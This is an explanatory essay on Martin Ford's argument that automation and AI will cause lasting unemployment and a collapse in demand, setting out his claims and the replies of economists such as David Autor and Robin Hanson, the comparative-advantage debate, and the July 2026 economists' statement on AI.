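# Economists' criticisms of Martin Ford's technological unemployment thesis, and his replies

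## Martin Ford's argument for lasting unemployment

Martin Ford is an author who has argued since 2009 that computers and robots will eventually do most routine work, leaving a large part of the population without jobs and the economy short of customers. He founded a Silicon Valley software firm and holds degrees in computer engineering and business, but he is not an economist. He first made the case in the self-published *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and reached a far larger public with *Rise of the Robots* (2015), a bestseller. He then published *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) and *Rule of the Robots* (2021), and a revised *Rise of the Robots* came out in June 2026.

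Ford got the idea from his own business. His company used to ship its programs on disks, which people had to make, pack and deliver, according to *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013), an Associated Press profile. Ford saw better software reduce the need for these workers, and during the 2008 financial crisis he began to wonder whether the same thing was happening everywhere.

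Ford feared technological unemployment, which is joblessness that arises when machines eliminate jobs faster than people find new ones. *The rise of the robots*, a 2013 column on the same worry, credits the phrase to the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In an early blog post, *Long Term Unemployment*, Ford also writes about structural unemployment, which remains after a recession ends because the economy no longer needs the workers it has. This possibility mattered in 2009, when millions were out of work and nobody could say how many would find jobs again in a recovery. In *To the Jobless Economy*, an op-ed for Project Syndicate, Ford complained that most economists dismiss the possibility of structural unemployment, often with derision.

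In his 2009 book, Ford accepts economists' explanation of why technology has not so far caused widespread, lasting unemployment. When a machine raises labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, the product gets cheaper. Customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and the firms that receive the money hire people. Ford claims that this mechanism will stop working.

### The steps of the argument

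1. Most jobs are predictable. In *Rise of the Robots* Ford prefers that word to "routine" and offers a test: if another person could learn a job by studying a detailed record of everything its holder has done, an algorithm may someday learn it too. Plenty of educated people fail the test. His example is the radiologist, who trains for at least thirteen years after high school.

2. Software and robots learn such work in every industry at once. Farm machinery drove people into factories and factory automation drove them into services, so there was always somewhere to go. Information technology is general-purpose and leaves no such refuge.

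3. New industries employ few people, because their founders build labor-saving technology in from the start. Ford points to Google and Facebook, whose staffs are tiny beside their market value.

4. Retraining therefore fails. The Los Angeles Times' review, *‘Rise of the Robots’ and the threat of a jobless future*, picks out Ford's image for this: the skills ladder is really a pyramid, with little room at the top. In the 2009 book he adds that young people who give up on college will crowd into the trades and push out those who would otherwise have held those jobs.

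5. Jobs and wages shrink. Past what Ford calls the tipping point, firms meet new demand by buying machines instead of hiring.

6. Consumer spending falls, since the workers are also the customers. People who still have jobs begin to save out of fear, sales drop further, and more layoffs follow.

7. The government then has to supply the income that jobs used to supply.

Ford's argument depends almost entirely on the tipping point. Cheaper goods leave consumers with more money to spend, and as long as some of it goes to labor-intensive industries, workers who lose one job can find another. Ford therefore has to show that automation will spread to those industries too. In 2015 he conceded that two very large ones, health care and higher education, had so far resisted it. He saw this as a further burden on households, which must pay ever more for both, but an economist could as easily see it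 as a sign that spending still goes to labor.

Ford's statistics are suggestive but not conclusive. He reports that a typical American production or nonsupervisory worker earned about 13 percent less in 2013 than in 1973 after inflation, while productivity rose by 107 percent. These figures are evidence about who receives the gains from machinery, but they reveal little about whether people can find work. He also cites a Washington Post report that the first decade of the century produced no net new jobs, for the first time since the Depression. But that decade began near the peak of a boom and ended in the worst slump since the 1930s, so the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is.

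### Workers as customers

Ford's argument about demand started as a thought experiment. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, he pictures the world's consumers as roughly a billion points of light drifting through a dark tunnel, with each light's brightness representing that person's purchasing power. Screens line the walls, each belonging to a business. When a light touches a screen, the light dims slightly and the screen brightens, and soon the lights of that business's employees brighten too.

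Ford then supposes that perhaps 40 or 50 percent of average workers lose their jobs to machines. Business owners have more to spend at first because their wage bills have fallen, but their firms now have fewer customers to attract. The firms cannot return the machines they have bought, so they cut more staff, which removes more customers, and eventually the owners' purchasing power falls too. Ford also gives the example of a salesman with an hour to sell as many $50 phones as he can, who would do better with a thousand ordinary people than with Bill Gates and Warren Buffett. In an online reply to a reader, Ford put the point in terms of national accounts, in which consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP.

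Ford's tunnel thought experiment assumes that people who lose their jobs cannot find others, so it cannot show whether they will. It shows only what might happen to demand if they did not. He looks for a historical check in the slave economy of the American South, where unpaid labor concentrated wealth and left most people poor, but that economy lasted for over two hundred years without spiraling downward. He explains this by saying that cotton exports brought in money from outside, whereas the world as a whole has nobody to export to. That may be right, but the parallel then provides little independent evidence for the downward spiral.

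Ford wants to preserve the market, which he ranks with the wheel among human inventions, by making sure people can still afford to buy things. He does not propose to stop automation. His 2009 scheme would pay most people a tax-funded income that varied with their conduct, for instance by rewarding behavior that spares the environment. The average person would then contribute to the economy mainly by consuming rather than working. By 2015 he was recommending a guaranteed basic income, paid whether or not people had work. The Los Angeles Times reviewer found the logic sound but thought the idea had almost no chance politically.

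### Three claims that often travel together

Ford argues that many jobs will disappear, that the resulting unemployment will be permanent, and that demand will collapse. Summaries of his argument tend to merge these three claims. For example, Worrall (2015), in *Will the Rise of The Robots Implode the World Economy?*, introduces him to National Geographic's readers as warning of mass unemployment and economic collapse, as though the first automatically led to the second.

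Few economists would dispute that many existing jobs will be lost, and Ford himself recalls that the mechanization of farming eliminated millions. But unemployment would be permanent only if the economy also stopped producing new work that ordinary people can do. Even a long list of occupations that could be automated is not evidence that this will happen.

Whether demand collapses also depends on what happens to the money once paid as wages. If the owners of the machines spend or invest it, production can stay high while millions are out of work. The economist Robin Hanson made roughly this reply to Ford in 2009. Ford's own remedy, a guaranteed income, also assumes that demand can continue without employment, since people without jobs would keep buying. Evidence for one of these claims should therefore not automatically count as evidence for the others, though much of the argument on both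 sides has treated it that way.

### What Ford forecast, and for when

Ford (2009) replied to Hanson that October in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, writing that the automation of most routine jobs "could potentially happen in the next couple of decades," or by about 2029. He similarly writes in his book that machines may approach the necessary skill "within a decade or two." But the proposition he formally sets out to test there has a much later limit, 2089, when a child born in 2009 would turn eighty. The Associated Press used the later date, describing a scenario in which 75 percent of American workers are unemployed by 2089.

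Depending on the passage, the period Ford's forecast covers is either nearly over or has barely begun. In a later interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he again gave "the next couple of decades" for office work, which pushed the end date back. A critic who points to a good year for employment and a defender who says it is still early can both quote him fairly.

Ford's 2009 argument requires only that machines perform a narrow set of tasks as well as an average worker. "I am not talking about true machine intelligence," he told Hanson, adding that theoretical physicists would still have jobs. The argument also doesn't depend on the singularity, the hypothetical moment at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress runs out of control. In his view, such limited machines could do most jobs because those jobs use so little of a person's mind, which is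 also why so many of them are boring. To refute the argument, a critic would therefore have to show that ordinary jobs demand more judgment than they appear to, not just that computers lack general intelligence.

### The thesis in 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI system that was also cheap to run. Ford responded by giving his first book away. In *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, Ford (2025) says that the book's thought experiment is "completely independent of the details of the technology." The tunnel is independent of those details because it assumes capable machines, but the case for expecting such machines does depend on them, and Ford's emphasis in making that case has shifted.

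Ford said when announcing the revised *Rise of the Robots* that he had updated it extensively to cover robotics and generative AI. The publisher's description (Basic Books, *Rise of the Robots*, 2026) says AI is poised to replace workers including attorneys, financial analysts and software developers, the last of which is Ford's own profession. He had warned educated workers before, but they now come first in the description, ahead of the manual workers threatened by robots.

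*AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, which Ford published in In These Times on August 27, 2026, goes further. Ford attributes the new alarm to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text. He quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could destroy half of entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years, and Jim Farley of the Ford Motor Company, who soon afterwards extended the forecast to half of all white-collar workers in the United States. He also describes Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all human labor and puts the potential gain at the $18 trillion a year that American workers earn.

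Ford also points to the estimated $410 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent in 2025. He argues that investment on that scale must eventually earn a return, and that an obvious way to get one is to sell companies the means to cut their payrolls. He concludes that a new social contract will become "inevitable."

The argument gives a good reason to think that AI companies will try to automate office work, but whether they will succeed and whether the people they displace will stay unemployed are separate questions. The forecasts come from executives, some of whom sell the technology, and they cover job losses but not whether those losses will be permanent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market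 as of July 2026.

In an interview published that same August under the title *Rise of the Robots* (2026), Ford said that AI will not take most jobs until models can learn on the job, as new employees do. This condition qualifies his 2015 argument, which suggested that the record a worker left behind would provide nearly all the training an algorithm needed.

### The main objections

Economists who reject the general thesis say it commits the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Others appeal to history. Ford (2010), in *Econometrics and Technological Unemployment*, quotes an irate economist who accuses him by name of repeating a centuries-old "technology kills jobs" argument. A subtler objection is that people could keep working even if machines did every task better, because people would still have a comparative advantage in some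 tasks, that is, they would give up less by doing them than machines would. Ford (2009) tries to answer this objection in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines*. In Overcoming Bias' *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, Hanson dismisses Ford's economics as "misguided intuitions" and maintains that producers can prosper by serving the rich, so inequality need not bring the economy down. Another argument against the general thesis is that labor productivity would grow fast if machines were rapidly replacing workers, but it has grown slowly. Unemployment, which should have been creeping upward on Ford's account, also fell to very low levels in the late 2010s.

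## Whether new jobs will keep replacing old ones

Miller and Atkinson (2013) make the lump-of-labor objection most fully in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs, or Making Them?*, which they wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington technology policy think tank that Atkinson led for many years. American unemployment was still above seven percent, and many people blamed machines. Miller and Atkinson list some twenty writers and public figures who did so, including Ford, the economists Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, and President Obama, and call them "neo-Luddites."

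Miller and Atkinson's argument relies on a mechanism that Ford expects to break down. When goods get cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the firms selling those things hire more workers. They add that some of the savings may go to the remaining staff as higher wages or to shareholders as profits, and that these people spend money too. Money that people put aside lowers interest rates and so encourages investment, though Miller and Atkinson admit that this may not happen in a recession. They also think customers will never run out of things to buy, because "human wants are close to infinite," and that even a household whose income rose to a million dollars a year would find ways to spend it.

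Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 chairs a week, which sell for $100 each. A new machine doubles output per worker, and competition halves the price. If sales triple, the firm needs 150 workers. If sales rise only by half, to 1,500 chairs, it needs 75, and 25 people lose their jobs. But customers then spend $75,000 a week on chairs instead of $100,000. If they spend the other $25,000 in industries that, like the chair maker, employ one person for every $1,000 of weekly sales, those industries need 25 more people, as many as the chair maker let go. If the money goes to an industry that employs one person for every $5,000 of weekly sales, only five people find work there.

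Someone who counts only the 25 lost jobs commits the lump-of-labor fallacy, but it is less clear that Ford does. In the sentence Miller and Atkinson quote, he warns that as jobs and incomes vanish, "the bulk of consumers will lack the income" to keep demand growing. This claim is about purchasing power and doesn't assume a fixed amount of work.

They come closer to Ford's argument when they address people who accept that new jobs will appear but expect machines to do those as well. They reply that the economy is too varied for machines to take over everywhere at once, and that endless wants "will require labor to fill them." But Ford disputes precisely that filling those wants will require labor. Later they concede that "it is hard to imagine why labor would be useful" if machines mastered non-routine physical work, new information and unstructured problems, though they regard this as science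 fiction. Their disagreement with Ford is therefore mostly about what machines will be able to do, and has little to do with the fallacy.

### Ford's answer to the charge

Ford had already replied to other critics in a June 2010 blog post, *The Lump of Labour Fallacy — and Virtual Reality*. He grants that human wants have no limit and that the work to be done "may well be infinite," but writes, "I just think that machines will be able to do the work." Economists point out that human labor is scarce, and Ford answers that the world's supply of sand is limited too. He adds that many of our newer wants are digital, such as Facebook, Twitter and streaming video. Because server farms do nearly all of the work involved, he argues, someone who loses a factory job is unlikely to find another "delivering Tweets."

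The first part of this reply is sound as far as it goes. Someone who thinks that work is unlimited and that machines will do it has not committed the lump-of-labor fallacy, though he may be wrong about the machines. The part about digital wants is weaker. Facebook and Twitter are free, so a chair buyer who starts using them still has the $25,000 to spend on something else, quite possibly something that takes a lot of labor.

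The first reader to comment on the post accused Ford of restating the fallacy and then declaring it true. The reader argued that there is an infinite amount of work but nobody can build an infinite number of machines, so some work must always be left for people. The reader added that people will want the company of other people in any case. Another commenter, who had published two articles on the fallacy, replied that only work somebody will pay for matters here. That seems right, because a shortage of machines would leave people with something to do but wouldn't guarantee them a living wage. The wage problem is part of the debate over comparative advantage.

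Ford doesn't discuss a further difficulty with his reply. His test of whether a job is predictable relies on a detailed record of the work, which a new occupation doesn't have. People would therefore have at least a head start in new work, until they had done enough of it for a machine to copy. This fits fairly well with the condition Ford added in 2026, that AI must first be able to learn on the job.

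In the June 2010 post, Ford also said he expected college-educated knowledge workers to "get hit hard within the next decade." Unemployment was very low at the end of that decade, so he was at least too early.

### The historical record

The MIT labor economist David Autor argues against the general thesis of technological unemployment using the example of American agriculture, which employed 41 percent of workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), he doubts that farmers in 1900 could have foreseen how many people health care, finance and consumer electronics would later employ. The share of the population in paid work rose over the century as women took jobs outside the home, and unemployment fluctuated with the business cycle but showed no long-term increase.

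*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) quotes a warning much like Ford's from a February 1961 TIME article, which said that automation was starting to eliminate office jobs and that the new industries had few places for the unskilled. In 1964, President Johnson appointed a commission on the subject, which concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." The commission nevertheless recommended a guaranteed minimum income for each family, as Ford would half a century later.

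Miller and Atkinson also cite the McKinsey Global Institute, which found that employment fell while productivity rose in only one percent of the ten-year periods between 1929 and 2009. The 71 periods overlap, so they provide far less evidence than 71 independent tests would, but they are still hard to reconcile with any claim that rising productivity normally reduces employment. Miller and Atkinson add that the monthly job figures don't show how much turnover there is. American employers eliminated 13.1 million jobs in 2011 but created 15.7 million, so a long list of layoffs is weak evidence of a shortage of work.

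Most economists accept this history. In a University of Chicago poll from February 2014, 88 percent of a panel of leading academics agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. But 43 percent also agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why the median wage had stagnated, and only 28 percent disagreed. Autor, who was on the panel, found this stunning. Economists who rejected Ford's conclusion about jobs seem to have often accepted something like his complaint about pay.

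Autor admits that the historical record alone cannot settle whether new jobs will keep replacing old ones. We also need to know why they did so in the past. Farm workers found new jobs because factories and offices needed work done that machines couldn't do.

### Why machines left work for people

Autor explains that for most of the history of computing, programmers had to write down every step of a task before a computer could do it. They can do this for tasks like payroll or filing, which Autor calls "routine," meaning that explicit rules cover them completely, however interesting they are. But people also do many things without being able to say how, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognizing a bird from a glimpse. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we know more than we can tell."

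Most jobs combine routine and non-routine tasks. When a machine takes over the routine ones, the rest become more valuable, and so does the worker who can do them. This is complementarity, which Autor thinks journalists and even experts tend to overlook. He illustrates it with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a single failed step ruins the whole product.

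If a product takes ten steps and a worker gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the product comes out right only about 35 percent of the time. Improving one step to 95 percent adds about two percentage points. If a machine does the other nine steps perfectly, the same improvement adds five points, so skill at the remaining step is worth about two and a half times as much. But if the machine does all ten steps, the worker's skill is worth nothing to the firm.

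Autor's best-known example, drawn from work by the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet banks employed about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. From 1988 to 2004 the average branch cut its teller staff by over a third, while banks increased their urban branches by more than 40 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

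The bank teller case is a good example of complementarity but not a very strong one. The fall of a third in tellers per branch and the rise of 40 percent in branches roughly cancel out, deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers became a smaller share of all workers. The figures stop in 2010, when few people banked by phone. Autor warns against treating the case as typical, noting that a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see his wages fall.

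New occupations also help replace lost jobs. Autor cites research by Jeffrey Lin on the job titles that the census added in the 1980s and 1990s. Most involved either new technology, like web developer, or new personal services, like personal chef. The second group matters more for the dispute with Ford, because demand for personal chefs comes from richer customers and has very little to do with computers.

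But even in the period when complementarity worked best, many people's new jobs were worse than their old ones. Four middle-skill groups (sales, office work, production, and operators and laborers) fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Employment grew in high-skill and low-skill jobs, and after 2000 pay in the low-wage service jobs fell.

### Ford's criticism of Autor

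Ford had read Autor, but Autor's 2015 article never mentions Ford, and the 2014 paper does not list him in its references. Autor was answering the general thesis, mainly as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT had put it.

In August 2010 Ford published *Structural Unemployment*, a post subtitled "The Economists Just Don't Get It." He blamed technology above all for the high unemployment of the time and dismissed two other explanations. One was that people couldn't move to find work because they owed more on their houses than the houses were worth. Ford asked where they would have moved to, since hardly any large city had low unemployment. The other was that workers lacked the right skills. Ford replied that if this were true, employers would be training them, and few were. He attributed economists' neglect of technology to "pure denial."

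One reader objected that economics journals were full of research on technology and employment. Ford replied in the comments that he had looked and found little, but he named one well-known paper, which Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote in 2003. They found that computers replace people mainly in routine tasks. Ford complained that their data ran from 1960 to 1998 and that, apart from a footnote on neural networks, they ignored how fast computing power was growing. "The problem is that the data is always out of date," he wrote. In the same comment, he acknowledged that his thesis might be wrong.

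The criticism of the 2003 paper is fair. The paper's finding described computers that followed written rules, and nobody could assume it would hold for other kinds. But Ford's general complaint about data goes too far, because it could be used to dismiss evidence against almost any forecast. It also seems inconsistent with the post, where he treats the unemployment of 2010 as a sign that his forecast was already coming true.

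### Machines that learn from examples

By 2015 Autor had taken up the question that Ford accused economists of ignoring. He wrote that machine learning might get around Polanyi's paradox, because a machine could learn a task by "studying successful examples of the task being carried out by others." Ford's test of a predictable job, published the same year, was very similar. Although they agreed on how machines might learn such work, they disagreed about how much of it machines would learn.

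Autor was unimpressed by the results so far. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy but had also named Toronto as a U.S. city, and Google had needed 16,000 processors to pick out cats in videos. He suspected that a machine might never recognize chairs reliably without understanding that people sit on them. But he called these systems prototypes and reported that some researchers expected them to match or exceed human abilities.

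That caution was wise, because large language models can now write a persuasive paragraph and develop a hypothesis, two of Autor's examples of things people do without being able to explain how. Cracking an egg, another of his examples, remains harder for machines. Polanyi's paradox is no longer a good guide to which office tasks computers can do, as it was in 2003.

Autor's other arguments still hold. Cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, and a machine that does most of a job makes the rest of it more valuable. But Autor had also explained why machines would always leave part of the work to people, and that explanation largely no longer applies to office work. An economist who expects people to keep office jobs now needs another reason, for example that customers prefer to deal with a person, or that somebody has to take responsibility when things go wrong.

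One of Autor's own tests would also give a different result today. He noticed that highly skilled occupations had grown more slowly since 2000 and asked whether computers had begun to replace professionals. He thought not, because firms replacing professionals would be investing heavily in computers and software, and in early 2014 such investment was only 3.5 percent of GDP, no higher than in 1995. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which is the kind of surge he was looking for. This spending does not prove that machines are replacing professionals, since investors can be wrong, but a lack of investment is no longer an argument against it.

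In 2015 Autor described complementarity as something that usually comes with automation, but he now seems to regard it as something people have to aim for. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sets out a framework for AI that increases the need for human expertise rather than displacing workers. In an interview that the podcast Pitchfork Economics re-released in February 2026, Autor similarly argues that AI could help rebuild the middle class if people share the gains broadly.

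### The economists' statement of July 2026

Many other economists took the same position that summer. On July 13, 2026, Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a three-paragraph statement on AI and the economy. The official announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), lists more than 200 signers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Nusca's *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (2026) gives nearly 200, including 15 laureates. Two days later there were almost 2,000 signers, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

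The statement opens, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signers warn of "an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster. They list "risks, including large-scale job displacement," and "opportunities such as major gains in living standards." They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "act now" to understand these changes and build what is needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society."

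Some of the signatures were surprising. The Next Web noted that Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, had long played down fears about AI and jobs. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about disruption in the near term. MIT's Stone Center says its co-directors, including Autor, also signed. The signatures of Krugman, Cowen and Brynjolfsson were less surprising, since Miller and Atkinson had listed all three beside Ford in 2013. Other signers, such as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, work for companies that sell the technology.

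The signers agree with Ford that AI could soon displace workers on a large scale, so they don't dismiss the idea as an elementary mistake. But they say only that this "could" happen, and they don't predict permanent unemployment or a collapse in demand. They also hope to steer AI toward complementing people, which makes sense only if people will still have plenty of work to do. Ford expects machines to take most of that work and would rather replace the lost income.

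The critics who attracted attention did not accuse the signers of the "We Must Act Now" statement of the lump-of-labor fallacy. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing," and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, the economics writer Noah Smith explained that he held back his signature because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were.

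Most of the 16 leading economists the Wall Street Journal had surveyed a month earlier did not expect AI to reduce employment. Eight expected no net change, three expected growth and five expected losses, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

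## Comparative advantage, consumer demand and the exchange with Robin Hanson

Autor attributed the survival of jobs to tasks that machines could not do. In 2009 Free Exchange, The Economist's economics blog, gave Ford a reason to expect work for people even if machines could do everything. Ford quotes the blogger in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* as being "pretty sanguine" because technology costs money and people would always have a comparative advantage in something. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* goes further and treats work for people as guaranteed.

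### How the objection works

Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 10 reports or pack 20 parcels, while a person can write 1 report or pack 8 parcels. The robot is better at both. But if the person packs for an hour, the robot saves the 24 minutes it would have needed for those 8 parcels and can write 4 reports instead. If the person writes for an hour, the robot saves only 6 minutes. So the person should pack while the robot writes.

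The firm will pay the person no more than the robot time is worth. If a robot hour costs $100, 24 minutes cost $40. If the firm can get as many robots as it wants for $5 an hour, the same 24 minutes cost $2.

| | Robot hour costs $100 | Robot hour costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a parcel packed by robot | $5 | $0.25 |
| Cost of a report written by robot | $10 | $0.50 |
| Most a person can earn in an hour of packing | $40 | $2 |
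| Most a person can earn in an hour of writing | $10 | $0.50 |
| Reports that an hour's packing can buy | 4 | 4 |

Free Exchange was right that the person has something useful to do at either price, but comparative advantage doesn't set a floor under the wage. The federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25 an hour, so the $2 job would be illegal and a packer who could earn only $2 would be unemployed.

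### Ford's reply

In November 2009, Ford answered the comparative advantage argument by comparing a tractor with a team of oxen. The tractor is better at every job, but the oxen must be less far behind at some, perhaps plowing small fields. Farmers in rich countries still got rid of their oxen. Ford gives two reasons: the tractor's lead was too large, and factories can make more tractors. If tractors were scarce, farmers would save them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to oxen, but a farmer can buy as many as he needs and must do so to keep up with his neighbors. Ford adds that a brain surgeon who cooks well may still hire a cook because the surgeon's hours are limited, but that nobody would need either of them if machines could do both jobs and firms could copy the machines.

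The size of the machine's lead matters less than Ford thinks. If the robot became ten times faster at both tasks, an hour of a person's packing would save it only 2.4 minutes, but those minutes would be worth $40 as long as robots were scarce and parcels still cost $5. Copying the robot brings the wage down. Copying also explains what happened to the oxen, whose work became worth less than their feed even though they never lost their comparative advantage.

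Ford starts from a similar idea in the introduction to *Rise of the Robots*. He writes that machines used to be tools that made workers more productive, but now they are "turning into workers."

In a comment on the 2009 post, James D. Miller called Ford's argument "mathematically impossible." Ford replied that he accepted the mathematics but saw no point in a wage "so low as to be meaningless." He asked for examples of people who compete directly with far better machines and earn a living. Miller suggested dishwashers and peasants, but Ford thought these examples proved his own point. Miller answered that an American dishwasher can buy more than at least 90 percent of the people who have ever lived.

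Miller had a better argument, that wages should be measured by what they buy. In the last row of the table, an hour's packing buys four reports whether robots are expensive or cheap, because cheap robots lower prices along with wages. But this is true only of things that robots can make. Cheaper robots do not create more land, and a packer whose pay falls from $40 an hour to $2 may no longer be able to afford the rent. Miller allowed an exception for scarce resources, such as land, that workers need but do not own. Ford had already made a practical version of this point in October, in his *Response to Robin Hanson*, and it supports his case much better than the oxen do. He argued that even if everything at Wal-Mart were free, many low-paid workers would still struggle to pay for housing and health care.

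### Will machine time stay expensive?

Another reader of Ford's post pointed out that robots need metal and electricity, which would become more expensive as firms built more robots. Econlib, an economics website, published a modern version of this argument in May 2026. A weaver's apprentice in nineteenth-century Lancashire wound bobbins all day, although the master could wind them faster, because the master's time was worth more at the loom. For AI, the scarce resource is compute, the processing power it runs on. The article suggests that people will keep the parts of a radiologist's job that involve talking to patients and colleagues, because the compute needed for those conversations could read thousands of other scans instead.

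But compute is getting cheaper very fast. According to the article, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The article's response is that chips are approaching physical limits, with room for only about a 140-fold improvement in density. This is not very reassuring, because chips did not become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the savings must have come from elsewhere. Even a further 140-fold fall in costs would cut the price of a $100 robot hour to about 70 cents. The article's more persuasive arguments are that AI will always need land and electricity, and that demand for compute may grow faster than its cost falls.

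Econlib also describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's skills. This is very close to Ford's point about copying and to the $2 wage in the example. In a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would greatly raise growth and reduce labor's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to expect that people will have some kind of work, but not that it will pay well.

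### Hanson's growth model

Robin Hanson of George Mason University had spent nine years in artificial intelligence research and agreed with Ford that machines would eventually do almost every job. He disagreed about what would happen to the economy. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 1998, begins with a standard formula for output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how much each input matters. Hanson's one unusual step is to let L include both people and machines that can replace a human worker.

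At first such machines cost too much to build, and wages rise as the economy grows. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep building them as long as they earn a profit, and wages then fall along with the price of computers. Hanson sets α at 0.25. If machines multiply the workforce by 16 and nothing else changes, output only doubles, so each worker's wage falls to an eighth of what it was. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also argues from diminishing returns that human wages could fall below what people need to live.

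Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. When computers are only a tool, their exponent is 0.02 and the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. When they also supply the labor, the exponent rises to 0.27, annual growth rises to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months. People can still become rich in this economy if they keep a constant share of the capital. Their wages can also rise if customers insist that people provide some services, for instance because human service carries status. If such work kept an exponent of 0.05, output would double every 27 months.

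Such an acceleration has not happened yet. Hanson noted that a projection from past growth put its start around 2025, though with great uncertainty.

### Who would buy the output?

Ford found these results "quite counterintuitive," because workers are also customers. Hanson's model allows investment to make up for lost consumer spending, but Ford, speaking as a business owner, could think of no good reason to invest except to sell more to consumers later. He also thought it circular to expect people to live off their shares, because shares are valuable only if investors expect future sales, and those sales would depend on people already having income from shares.

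In an online comment, Ford illustrated the point with General Motors. The steel the company buys does not count separately toward GDP because its value is already included in the price of the car, which a person eventually has to buy. Machines use up steel and fuel, but they are not customers. This is correct for steel, but a new robot counts as investment, so firms that buy robots add to demand, at least while they expect somebody to buy what the robots make.

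Hanson replied that Ford was confusing the value of capital with the income it produces. If labor receives a smaller fraction of income, the owners of capital must receive a larger one, whatever happens to share prices. They can spend that money, and firms can make what the owners want to buy.

Hanson was right about the accounting, but his 1998 model cannot settle the dispute because he assumed that people consume or invest everything the economy produces, which rules out a shortage of demand.

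In his reply, Ford then asked readers to imagine the transition, using the possibility from Hanson's paper that machines could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent within four years. In his scenario, unemployment passes 15 percent and the downward spiral described in his book begins. At 20 percent, homeowners reason that they will lose their jobs anyway and that banks cannot evict everybody, so they stop paying their mortgages. Renters soon stop paying too. Ford did not see how the financial system would survive, writing, "I may be an economic rube, but I don't get it."

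Hanson accepted that a sudden change would be disruptive, but denied that the disruption had to reduce production. "Ford needs to learn some economics, or listen to some economists," he added. Ford responded with a Federal Reserve chart showing American output far below its potential after the financial crisis.

### A slump or a permanent shortage

Imagine an economy that produces $100 of goods. Workers earn $60 and spend all of it. Owners earn $40, consume half and invest half, so total spending is $100 and everything gets sold. Now suppose machines cut wages to $30 and raise the owners' income to $70. The owners still consume half, or $35. If they invest the other $35, total spending is again $100, as Hanson expects. But if they see no use for more factories and keep investing only $20, total spending is $85. Firms cannot sell the remaining $15 of goods, so they cut production.

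Ford's chart is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the second outcome is impossible. Demand can fall short, and mass mortgage defaults would damage the banks and make the shortfall worse. A rapid transition would be especially dangerous, because a factory built to make cheap phones cannot quickly switch to making yachts. But the slump in the chart followed a housing and banking crisis, not a wave of automation, and American output had passed its earlier peak by the end of 2011.

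The shortage would be permanent only if owners kept wanting to save more than firms wanted to invest and the authorities failed to correct it. A central bank can lower interest rates, which makes saving less attractive and investment cheaper. If investment in the example rises from $20 to $35, the shortage disappears. But cutting rates may not work if they are already close to zero, as they were in 2009, or if firms are too pessimistic to borrow at any interest rate. The central bank can then buy bonds to push down longer-term rates, though the effect is less certain.

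Transfers are more direct. If the government taxes the owners $30 and gives it to the workers, workers can again spend $60, and owners have $40 left to consume and invest as they did before. Ford's guaranteed income would work this way. He explicitly leaves government out when he describes consumption and investment both in "free fall", so his description shows what might happen if nobody intervened.

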